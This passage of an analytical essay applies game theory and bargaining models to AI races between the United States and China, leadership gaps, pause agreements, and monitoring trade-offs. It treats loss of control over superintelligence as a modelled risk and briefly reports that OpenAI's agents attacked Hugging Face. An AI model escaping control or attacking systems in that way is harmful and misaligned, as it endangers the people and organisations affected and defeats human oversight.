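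With fairly hostile teams (*e* = 0.8), a large gap of 0.6 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.9, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of nearly 0.3 instead of the 0.18 it would get by holding back. With a small gap of 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5 percent. Less hostility allows more safety in both cases. At *e* = 0.5, the large gap allows complete safety, and the small one allows a level of 0.2.

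The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. Δ measures the leader's head start relative to the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions. A seven-month lead is a Δ of about 0.6 if dropping them all would save a developer a year, but about 0.1 if it would save five years. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time AI developers could save this way, so we can't tell from the measured lead whether the United States is in the comfortable case or the desperate one.

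The relevant gap is also between the two best teams, whatever their nationality. With more teams, that gap is likely to be smaller. When *e* = 1 and capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If the two best developers are both American, the American lead over China does nothing to keep them from racing each other.

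### Knowing who is ahead

The leader in this example can be careful only because it knows how far behind the follower is. But Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes disaster more likely on average. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities that vary between 0 and 4, so that capability usually matters more than cutting corners. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is about 8 percent if each knows only its own capability, and about 23 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins, so its risks seldom lead to disaster. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever the two are close, even if both teams are strong.

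Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, thought it unrealistic that the higher score always wins, because a weaker research team can get lucky. They added decisiveness, a measure of how reliably the better performance wins. When decisiveness is extremely high, the leader in their model chooses the same safety level, Δ/*e*. When it is lower, cutting safety raises the chance of winning by less, so both sides cut less.

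Whether it is safer for states to know about their rivals depends on how decisive the race is. Two states that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and needn't compete hard, or that they are close and must. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, the second effect is stronger, so secrecy is safer. At lower decisiveness, openness is safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the safer choice switches at a decisiveness of 6, a value with no known equivalent in AI. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. But Moonshot outscored Grok 3 with far less computation, which suggests that the better-resourced side can't count on winning.

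These scenarios all assume that both sides have the same information, but in reality Washington and Beijing have unequal information. By testing China's published models, the American government may learn that it has time to spare. Beijing may still hurry if it can't tell how far behind it is.

The historical examples in the same study are better evidence that fear speeds a state up than that a lead slows it down. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Despite this tenfold lead, the United States had produced more than 1,000 by 1965. Similarly, scientists on the atomic bomb project pressed on partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. American intelligence had found by the end of 1944 that Germany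 was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued to its first test in July 1945. The leader didn't slow down in either case after learning that it was ahead, though the war with Japan gave the United States another reason to hurry with the bomb, and missile counts are weak evidence about safety.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice that looks more like government policy. Two states decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent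 figure after looking at surveys of experts.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both states *C*, and *C* can be larger than 1. That is the main departure from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model nothing is worse than the victory of a bitter enemy. Here a state can think that human extinction would be much worse than Chinese or American supremacy. A state's expected payoff is

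P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is its own safety level, *r* is its rival's, and each is 0.85 for racing or 1 for pausing. Racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.15 units of capability, and a quantity σ sets how much luck matters.

A state should pause when *C* is high enough that the payoff from pausing at least equals that from racing. The paper's formulas give the following minimum values of *C* when the winner takes everything and luck matters little (σ = 0.1).

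| Decision | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | Any value |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

This supports the claim for the leader. With no gap, a state would pause alone only if it thought loss of control was almost nine times as bad as victory was good, but with the gap, 1.4 times is enough for the leader. The gap also makes the follower less careful, because its chance of winning is 12 percent if both states pause and 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses. When *C* is 2, for example, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

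A lead therefore has a mixed effect on the chance that both states pause. Without a gap, a mutual pause is possible once *C* reaches 1.6, but until *C* reaches 8.9 each state will race if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. With the gap, a mutual pause is impossible below 3.6 and the only stable outcome above it. A smaller winner's advantage lowers all of these thresholds. More luck also lowers them when the states are level. For example, doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the 8.9 threshold to about 2.2.

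Other work also suggests that the follower is the main difficulty. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the study, a larger performance gap makes the race between bitter rivals more dangerous.

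The weakest assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is its idea of a pause. In the formulas, a pausing state moves more slowly but can still build superintelligence first, and without any risk. A leader with a gap of 0.2 has the same 88 percent chance of winning when both states pause as when both race. The formulas therefore describe careful development, but the paper presents its result as a case for a moratorium.

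The result changes if pausing means stopping completely. Suppose the rival keeps racing and *W* is 1. A state that stops is certain to lose but still bears the 15 percent risk from its rival, so its payoff is −0.15*C*. A state that also races gets 0.85 × P(win) − 0.15*C*. Racing is better however terrible *C* is and however large the lead, because stopping alone doesn't remove the danger. The argument that a lead gives room for caution therefore applies only to slowing down. Two states could still prefer a mutual stop to racing if both value the present situation enough.

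The paper also argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government's own estimate of *C* evidently doesn't consistently follow alarm among experts and voters. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

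### Spending the American lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in September that developers should slow down to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and use the time for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He believes the United States can slow down in this way without losing its lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants restrictions on chips for China and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, so that Beijing can't overtake during the slowdown.

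The American lead alone is too short for this plan. If China keeps its pace, the United States can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead before China gets there first. A delay of a year or two would exceed a lead of four to nine months by three to twenty months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true if the precautions take weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats going "as slowly as possible without losing to China" as a fallback if negotiations fail.

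Amodei could close part of the shortfall if chip controls and better security lengthened the lead, or if Chinese developers slowed down because they had fewer new American models to copy. But a longer lead can make the leader less safe if hostility also rises. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, this happens when the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while hostility rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because Δ/*e* falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Hostility could realistically rise. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what kind of lead Amodei wants, how large it must be, and how China would respond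 to it. Anyone proposing a plan that depends on the size of a lead ought to answer those questions.

Anthropic applies a version of the same argument to itself. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The news outlet Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is close to the rule the Armstrong model predicts. The most relevant lead is therefore often over another American company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, in which he says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the condition for a long pause will seldom hold, even while the United States is well ahead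 of China. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies, is meant to address this, and he says that some forms of it would need government support.

Yet Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without any incident forcing it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. This counts against a strict form of the claim, in which only a developer with a large lead can be cautious. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was willing to fall behind, because the company continued its other research and a main purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, which preserves a lead as well as improving safety. Lifland estimates from a model of AI progress that the delay will push dangerous capabilities back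 by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

President Trump has cited the American lead as a reason to reject restraint. Alberto reports that Trump turned down the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". This is also consistent with the models if the president thinks the winner takes nearly everything and loss of control is unlikely or not very harmful. A lead lets a state slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but a state that sees little danger has no reason to do so.

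### Telling room for caution from confidence

Since the same lead can support either policy, a government's claim to be ahead is no evidence that it will be careful. A better sign is whether its precautions grow and shrink with its lead. The events of 2026 don't fit that pattern well. In July, Kimi K3 made the American lead look smaller, and two months later Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both concern the danger of AI rather than the size of the lead. This is only one essay, but it suggests that a frightening incident can encourage more caution than an extra month or two of lead.

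Precautions also differ in how much they slow the leader down. A leader will guard its model weights and test for embarrassing failures even if it intends to race, because both protect its position. If it is using its lead for safety, it should be willing to delay capabilities it could otherwise have had, so its lead should shrink unless the follower slows down too. It should also be able to say beforehand how long the delay will last and what its researchers will do with the time. Amodei makes a related point about the 2023 calls for a pause, which he thinks made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

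A state would have to apply the delay to all its leading developers, or the nearest domestic rival would take the lead. This requires law or at least government pressure. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Trump opposed both pacing and binding AI rules at the beginning of December 2026, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. The American precautions of that autumn are therefore better evidence of how Anthropic behaves than of how the United States does.

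## What each side will concede when one is ahead

A state that won't slow down alone may do so if its rival does too, but the two must then agree on terms while one of them is ahead. Bargaining theory starts from each state's outside option, which is what it expects to get without a deal. No government will knowingly accept less than that. If a deal would produce more than the two outside options combined, the difference is the surplus, and the states negotiate over how to divide it.

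### A bargain between unequals, in numbers

Suppose a leader and a follower can divide a total value of 1 if both show restraint. If they race, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the winner takes everything, and the leader wins with probability *q*. Racing is therefore worth (1 − *p*)*q* to the leader and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) to the follower. This assumes that a catastrophe hurts both sides, whoever causes it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same assumption when it claims that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence.

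Let *q* be 0.8 and *p* be 0.2. The outside options are then 0.64 for the leader and 0.16 for the follower, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, as theory predicts for equally patient and skilful negotiators, each gains 0.1 from the deal. The leader ends up with 0.74, nearly three times the follower's 0.26.

The two outside options always add up to 1 − *p*, so the surplus equals *p* however large the lead is. The lead affects only how much each side gets. If the leader's chance of winning were only 0.6, the surplus would still be 0.2, and an even split would give 0.58 and 0.42. But if *p* were 0.02, the surplus would be only 0.02, and the cost of inspections could easily use it up.

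| Chance of catastrophe (*p*), with *q* = 0.8 | Outside options (leader, follower) | Surplus | Shares after an even split of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.784 and 0.196 | 0.02 | 0.794 and 0.206 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.74 and 0.26 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 and 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 and 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.62 and 0.38 |

Danger also makes the shares somewhat more equal, because a lead is worth less in a race that will probably end badly. Without danger, the leader could expect 0.8 from racing. At *p* = 0.2 it settles for 0.74, conceding 0.06 of its position in return for safety. In general it concedes *p*(*q* − ½), so a leader that thinks AI is nearly safe will concede almost nothing (0.006 when *p* is 0.02).

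These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *q* for AI. The example also assumes that the states can divide the benefits in any proportion. They can divide market access or money that way, but being first is harder to share.

### Equal terms or a frozen lead

The form of a treaty can determine each state's share before the two bargain over it. If both states stop at the same ceiling, the follower eventually catches up, and they end up with roughly equal shares. The leader would accept 0.5 only if racing were worth no more than that, which requires *p* to be at least 0.375. At *p* = 0.2 there is a surplus to divide, but the leader would reject a treaty on equal terms because racing is worth 0.64 to it.

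Alternatively, the two states could slow down in step and keep the distance between them, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Both would then do better than in a race at any *p* above zero. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two AI powers with similar payoffs. Both countries benefit from lower catastrophe risk and development costs, while their shares of strategic control stay the same. A frozen lead is therefore much easier for the leader to accept. The follower gets less than the 0.26 it could hope for from an even split, and it has to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasts.

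The two states could also agree on a common ceiling, with the follower making concessions elsewhere in exchange. Aarne and Petrie (2025) raise this possibility in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They study proposed devices on AI chips that would let a state prove how it uses the chips, or that would enforce agreed rules directly. In an appendix, they ask whether two powers would enter and stay in an agreement based on such devices.

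In this model, cooperating is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth U(W), and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. Catastrophe has probability P(doom) and includes war between the racing powers, loss of control and misuse. A state should therefore cooperate if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × its chance of winning is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie use sample values of U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. A state that valued extra resources as much as those it already had might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep its position would put it near 1. They base P(doom) on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 percent because the survey allowed for international coordination and the respondents probably didn't count lesser disasters, such as a great-power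 war.

With these values, a state already in the agreement would gain by breaking it only if that gave it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Getting the leader to join is harder because it starts with better odds. Aarne and Petrie write that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. But with their sample values, that leader would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from joining, so it would stay out unless P(doom) were above about 0.17. The 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues used falls just short of that, though it covers only loss of control. If winning were worth 2, P(doom) would have to exceed 0.375, the same threshold as in the worked example, where winning everything is also worth twice an equal share.

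The appendix also misstates the level of P(doom) above which no state would defect, however good its chances. It gives 1/U(W), which is two thirds at the sample values, but the formula yields 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third.

Aarne and Petrie add that the follower could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to an unwilling leader. At their sample values, the leader needs another 0.08 to cooperate, while the follower gets 1 inside the agreement but only 0.27 outside it. Even if the follower lost twice as much from each concession as the leader gained, it would keep 0.84. A lead of this size therefore need not prevent an agreement, but the follower would have to make concessions.

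The follower can accept this because states in the model value what they have more than what they might gain. Even with no risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower, a total of 1.5, compared with 2 from cooperation. Fear of losing ground can thus create a surplus without any shared danger. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake would assign a much higher U(W), and the surplus would shrink or vanish. Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, so the model may make racing look worse than it would to a real government.

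### When the two sides disagree about the danger

All of this assumes that both governments believe the same thing about *p*. Finke assumes that states entering an agreement would take the risks of AI about as seriously as states took nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that leading AI figures from both countries signed a 2023 statement to that effect, and argues that states willing to negotiate would probably share their conviction. The signatures are evidence that some experts held this view, but not that their governments did. The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't cover a negotiation in which one side fears the risks and the other only wants something in return.

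If the leader believes the chance of catastrophe is *p*ₗ and the follower believes it is *p*𝒇, the surplus becomes *q* × *p*ₗ + (1 − *q*) × *p*𝒇. This is an average of the two beliefs, weighted by each side's chance of winning. When the leader's chance of winning, *q*, is 0.8, its belief counts four times as much as the follower's.

If the follower puts the danger at 0.4 and the leader puts it at 0.02, the surplus from a deal is just under 0.1, and splitting it evenly gives the leader 0.83 and the follower 0.17. If these estimates are reversed, the surplus is more than three times as large, and the leader gets 0.64 and the follower 0.36. The side that fears the danger more concedes more, and a deal is much easier to reach when that side is the leader.

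This gives governments a reason to hide their fear. If both sides believe that *p* is 0.2, but the leader convinces the follower that it believes 0.02, the leader's share of an even split rises from 0.74 to 0.81. The follower can bluff in the same way. If both insist that there is no danger, there seems to be nothing to divide, and the talks fail although both would have gained from a deal. A government's calm public statements about AI are therefore weak evidence of what it believes, particularly just before a negotiation.

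Disagreement about the lead can also prevent a deal. If both sides put *p* at 0.1, but the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and the follower puts the leader's chance at only 0.6, the leader wants at least 0.72 and the follower at least 0.36, which adds up to more than 1. Such a disagreement is plausible because estimates of China's lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. Agreed methods for measuring capability could make a bargain possible even if they didn't make any model safer.

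### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

When each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, it may try to find out by waiting. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled this as a contest of endurance. Two states can cooperate on either of two sets of terms, and each prefers a different one. Until one gives in, both are worse off for having no agreement. He compares this to trade talks in which the United States and France each held out over a French concession.

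Let *D* be the difference between a state's better and worse terms, *c*₁ and *c*₂ the yearly costs of having no agreement, and *r* the rate at which both states discount the future. If the dispute isn't settled at once, the average delay is

*D* / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*]).

In Fearon's example, where *D* is 1, each state's cost is 5 and *r* is 10 percent a year, the average delay is one year. If the states discount the future by only 2 percent a year, the average delay rises to five years. Patient states care about all the years they would spend on worse terms and lose little by waiting, so they hold out longer. Earlier theorists had stressed that concern for the future helps states keep an agreement, but it also makes the agreement harder to reach.

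The expected duration of a deal also affects how hard states bargain over it. Fearon found that states should settle sooner if the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. For AI, this suggests that the United States and China would bargain much harder over a permanent ceiling than over a one-year trial. A trial would help less if both expected to renew it on the same terms, because they would then bargain as if it were permanent.

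Fearon treats the state with the lower cost of having no agreement as the more powerful one. If neither state knows the other's costs, the one that needs a deal less can prove it by holding out. In one version of the model, costs lie between 1 and 2 and the discount rate is 10 percent. A state with a cost of 1.5 is willing to wait about four years, and one with a cost of 1.9 only about six months. A weaker state will also accept more lopsided terms, because having no agreement costs it more.

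Fearon assumes that the harm from delay stays constant during the wait, which is unlikely with AI. A negotiation that takes years could last several times as long as a seven-month lead, and the systems would become more dangerous in the meantime. Rising danger is a reason to settle quickly, but a follower that expects to catch up, or a leader that expects to pull away, has an additional reason to wait.

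The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, standard theory predicts that they will agree at once. Fearon acknowledges that when they don't know each other's costs, long delays are possible but not inevitable.

The case studies Fearon reviews suggest that governments often fail to agree because they dislike the terms, not because they fear cheating. For example, Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But Fearon warns that this evidence is biased, since states seldom negotiate seriously unless they think they can enforce the result. When they don't think so, he expects vague commitments, talks about how monitoring might work, or no bargaining at all. The AI declarations since 2023 look much like these vague commitments,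 so we can't use them to judge how hard the leader would bargain over a real limit.

### Power to choose the deal, and power to remove the alternative

In the worked example with *p* = 0.2, any deal that gives the leader between 0.64 and 0.84 leaves both sides better off than a race would. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in a 1991 article on global communications that power decides which of the possible agreements states adopt. He thought scholars had focused too much on whether states can cooperate and neglected the fight over the terms.

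Krasner's cases suggest that a weaker state's consent matters when a stronger state can't solve a problem alone. Countries with satellites could photograph other countries without permission, and no international regime for remote sensing emerged. But countries that broadcast on the same radio frequency interfere with each other, so governments created rules for dividing the spectrum, and the rules changed as power shifted. AI resembles the radio spectrum if an accident in China can harm the United States. If Washington is ahead and believes it can protect itself without China's help, AI is more like satellite photography, and it will offer China little.

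Moe (2005), in *Power and Political Institutions*, objects that in accounts like Krasner's nobody loses, and power only determines how the parties divide their gains. He compares real coercion to a robbery in which the robber demands "your money or your life". The victim chooses to hand over his wallet and is better off than if he had refused, but the robber has taken away the option of walking on undisturbed.

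Lloyd Gruber showed how this can happen between states without any threat. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argued that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) but joined because they would otherwise be excluded from an arrangement that others would create anyway. In *Ruling the World* (2000), he called this "go-it-alone power". States that benefit from an institution have this power if they would still benefit without the states that lose from it.

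Moe's summary of the book counts Canada among the states that started NAFTA, which seems to contradict the earlier paper. Canada may have been in both positions. Its existing free trade agreement with the United States put pressure on Mexico, and Canada then faced exclusion itself when those two countries began to negotiate. Moe also cautions that it is hard to calculate what each government would have gained or lost in another scenario, so other scholars may dispute Gruber's cases.

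The worked example shows the same kind of loss if the two states were level at 0.5 each before either began to build advanced AI. Once the leader starts, the follower gets 0.16 if it races and 0.26 if it accepts a deal. It accepts the deal, which leaves it 0.10 better off than racing would. An observer who saw only the signing would think that both states had gained, but the follower is 0.24 worse off than it was before the leader began.

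The leader has go-it-alone power only if it would gain from a race that the follower refuses to settle. This requires 0.8 × (1 − *p*) to be greater than 0.5, so *p* must be below 0.375. Above that level of danger, the leader would do worse by starting a race than by not starting one, so go-it-alone power weakens as the shared danger grows.

A deal between the United States and China could take away other countries' alternatives. Moe points out that two groups strong enough to threaten each other can reach an agreement that suits them both and impose it on everyone else. If Washington and Beijing agreed on who may train large models, middle powers might have to accept the rules or do without the technology.

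### The weaker side's means of pressure

The follower can improve its terms by making failure to reach a deal worse for the leader. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, a side's share rises by half the difference between the harm it can threaten and the harm it would suffer by carrying out the threat. A follower that can threaten the leader with a loss of 0.10, while losing 0.02 itself, raises its share from 0.26 to 0.30 without having to act on the threat. The leader can use the same method by withholding chips, so the advantage goes to the side that can do more harm at less harm to itself.

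China's strongest economic leverage is its chokepoint in critical minerals. Beijing can tighten export licensing in stages and offer to relax it again, which makes the restrictions easy to trade for something else. Since using a chokepoint weakens it, China has reason to seek concessions while other countries still depend on its minerals.

The follower can also reduce the value of winning by publishing its models. In the worked example, the winner takes everything. Suppose instead that open-weight models let the loser keep 30 percent. With *p* still at 0.2, racing would be worth about 0.50 to the leader and 0.30 to the follower, and an even split of the surplus would give them 0.60 and 0.40. The leader would then accept even a treaty on equal terms, since racing would bring it slightly less than half.

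But releasing models might also increase *p* by giving dangerous capabilities to criminals and terrorists, who could attack China too. Because nobody can recall a published model, the follower can bargain only over future releases.

Refusing to take part is the simplest form of pressure. If restraint is impossible without the follower, its refusal eliminates the whole surplus. In the worked example, each side then loses 0.10, which is 14 percent of the leader's share and 38 percent of the follower's, so the follower must be willing to take a proportionally larger loss. Refusal works better against a frightened leader. A state with little AI industry gains much less by refusing, because the larger powers can achieve most of the restraint without it.

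An agreement can also give weaker members a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would lose some or all of their functions unless major states regularly approved updated rules. Any state whose approval was necessary could then hold up AI development everywhere. They note that some might welcome this as a way to force a fairer distribution of benefits or more safety. They also consider majority approval, but if only three states or blocs had a vote, two could make demands of the third. A leading state would foresee this and might refuse to join, or ask for something in return for accepting the veto.

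The most dangerous way to put pressure on the leading state is to threaten its AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers may soon be in a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in the Cold War. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage, so a state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, and might therefore not try. The paper says that it is describing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks, and that states would have to maintain this deterrence carefully to avoid escalation.

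If they are right, a follower could limit what the leader gains from being ahead without catching up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising for a related reason, which is that when each side can hold the other back, both slow down instead of speeding up as they would in a race. But it also lists serious weaknesses. Such threats could lead to military escalation, and they would probably delay the most advanced systems without permanently stopping progress. If developers made their projects very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

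Deterrence also requires the follower to know when the leader has gone too far, which is difficult when outsiders can't see what a data centre is training. The leader may also be better at sabotage, since the best American models did far better than Kimi K3 in the joint British and American hacking tests. China surely has other ways to conduct cyberattacks, but if AI becomes the main tool for them, threats of sabotage could favour the leader.

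## Whether an agreement between unequal states can be kept

Even when an agreement benefits both states, one of them may later want to break it. No court can force a great power to comply, so each side will do so only as long as it prefers staying in the agreement to leaving. Shifts in power make agreements much harder to keep, because a state that accepted poor terms while it was weak has less reason to honour them once it is strong.

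### Promises that a rising state can't make

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explained how a shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would have, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. The declining state could fight now and win a large share of what is in dispute. To prevent this, the rising state has to promise it at least as much in peace. But both sides know the rising state will be able to demand better terms later, so its promise isn't credible, even if the government making it is sincere.

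Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the value in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning is 0.2 today and will be 0.5 next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original value. If it waits, the rising state can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from a war and will accept no less, which leaves at most 0.60 for the declining state. A declining state that cares mainly about the long run will therefore fight now. If the rising state's chance grew only to 0.4, the declining state could keep 0.68 by waiting, so it would have no reason to fight.

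In general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus from a peaceful agreement. In AI negotiations, shared danger creates this surplus and therefore helps an agreement survive shifts in power. If the surplus is small, even a modest shift could end the agreement.

Either the United States or China could be the rising power. If China is catching up, the United States has a reason to use its lead before it disappears. If AI systems are speeding up American research so much that the lead is growing, China has a reason to act early, for instance by sabotage.

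Concessions can also shift power. A state that gives up a strategic mountain pass will face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation, and so will a leader that trades advanced chips for a safety commitment. In the version of Powell's model in which war always stays costly, such a shift makes war certain only if a single concession raises the recipient's chance of winning by a large step, which is 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake. This is an argument for releasing chips in small instalments.

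In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs that makes the problem look more manageable. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, which it can choose not to make. If rivals can see such an investment, they will attack before it makes the state stronger, so the state won't begin. War therefore requires uncertainty about what the state is doing. This argument applies only partly to AI, because companies build data centres to earn money and a government can't easily halt all that growth to calm a rival. But a secret training run is a deliberate investment of the kind they describe, so a state that expected others to notice it might not start.

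### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Monitoring can also make the monitored state less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this risk to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though they could usually save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer of them. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain it, since a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a serious military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack the base. In some cases no degree of openness meets both requirements.

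In one model of arms agreements, a state can arm secretly while another tries to detect it. The first state loses the rewards of the deal if it is caught, so it will comply if those rewards are large and detection is likely. Admitting inspectors makes detection more likely, but it can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. If they improve enough, the monitoring state will break the deal to exploit its advantage.

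Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow it. Iraq had no active weapons programme to hide, but other countries could not be sure of that, and their doubts contributed to the war of 2003. The other two cases are the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War, and together the three account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in two centuries. Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are an obstacle mainly because neither government dares to accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

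States have found it easiest to limit arms that they could count from outside. They can't check AI training that way, so inspectors would have to enter data centres. Those inspectors could learn training methods that account for part of American developers' lead. In China, inspections would reveal the layout and weaknesses of data centres to a country whose AI systems are better at hacking, which could leave China less able to resist if the agreement failed.

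Better technology won't necessarily remove this trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make compliance easier to check, but that the same improvements help states spy. A technology helps arms control only if it reveals whether a state is complying without revealing much else. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance that they were equal and vulnerable, and that an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. This objection is strong only if governments believe such a monopoly is possible.

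### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, works out how these pressures might develop over time. A leader and a follower agree to pause once AI can automate machine learning engineering. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one of them secretly resumes development. The response window is the time the other then has to act before it loses its advantage.

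The length of the leader's response window depends on how fast a cheating follower would catch up. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and fades as the two draw level. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *δ* the fraction that diffusion closes each month, and *G* the gap when the leader stops. In the simplest version, the follower catches up after

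ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

A follower that had been keeping pace before the halt was only *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months behind. If diffusion supplied four fifths of its progress, catching up takes about twice that lag, so a follower six months behind would need about a year. Gan takes the six months and the year from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With those figures, the full model, in which research speeds up over time, implies that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, though nobody has measured the real share.

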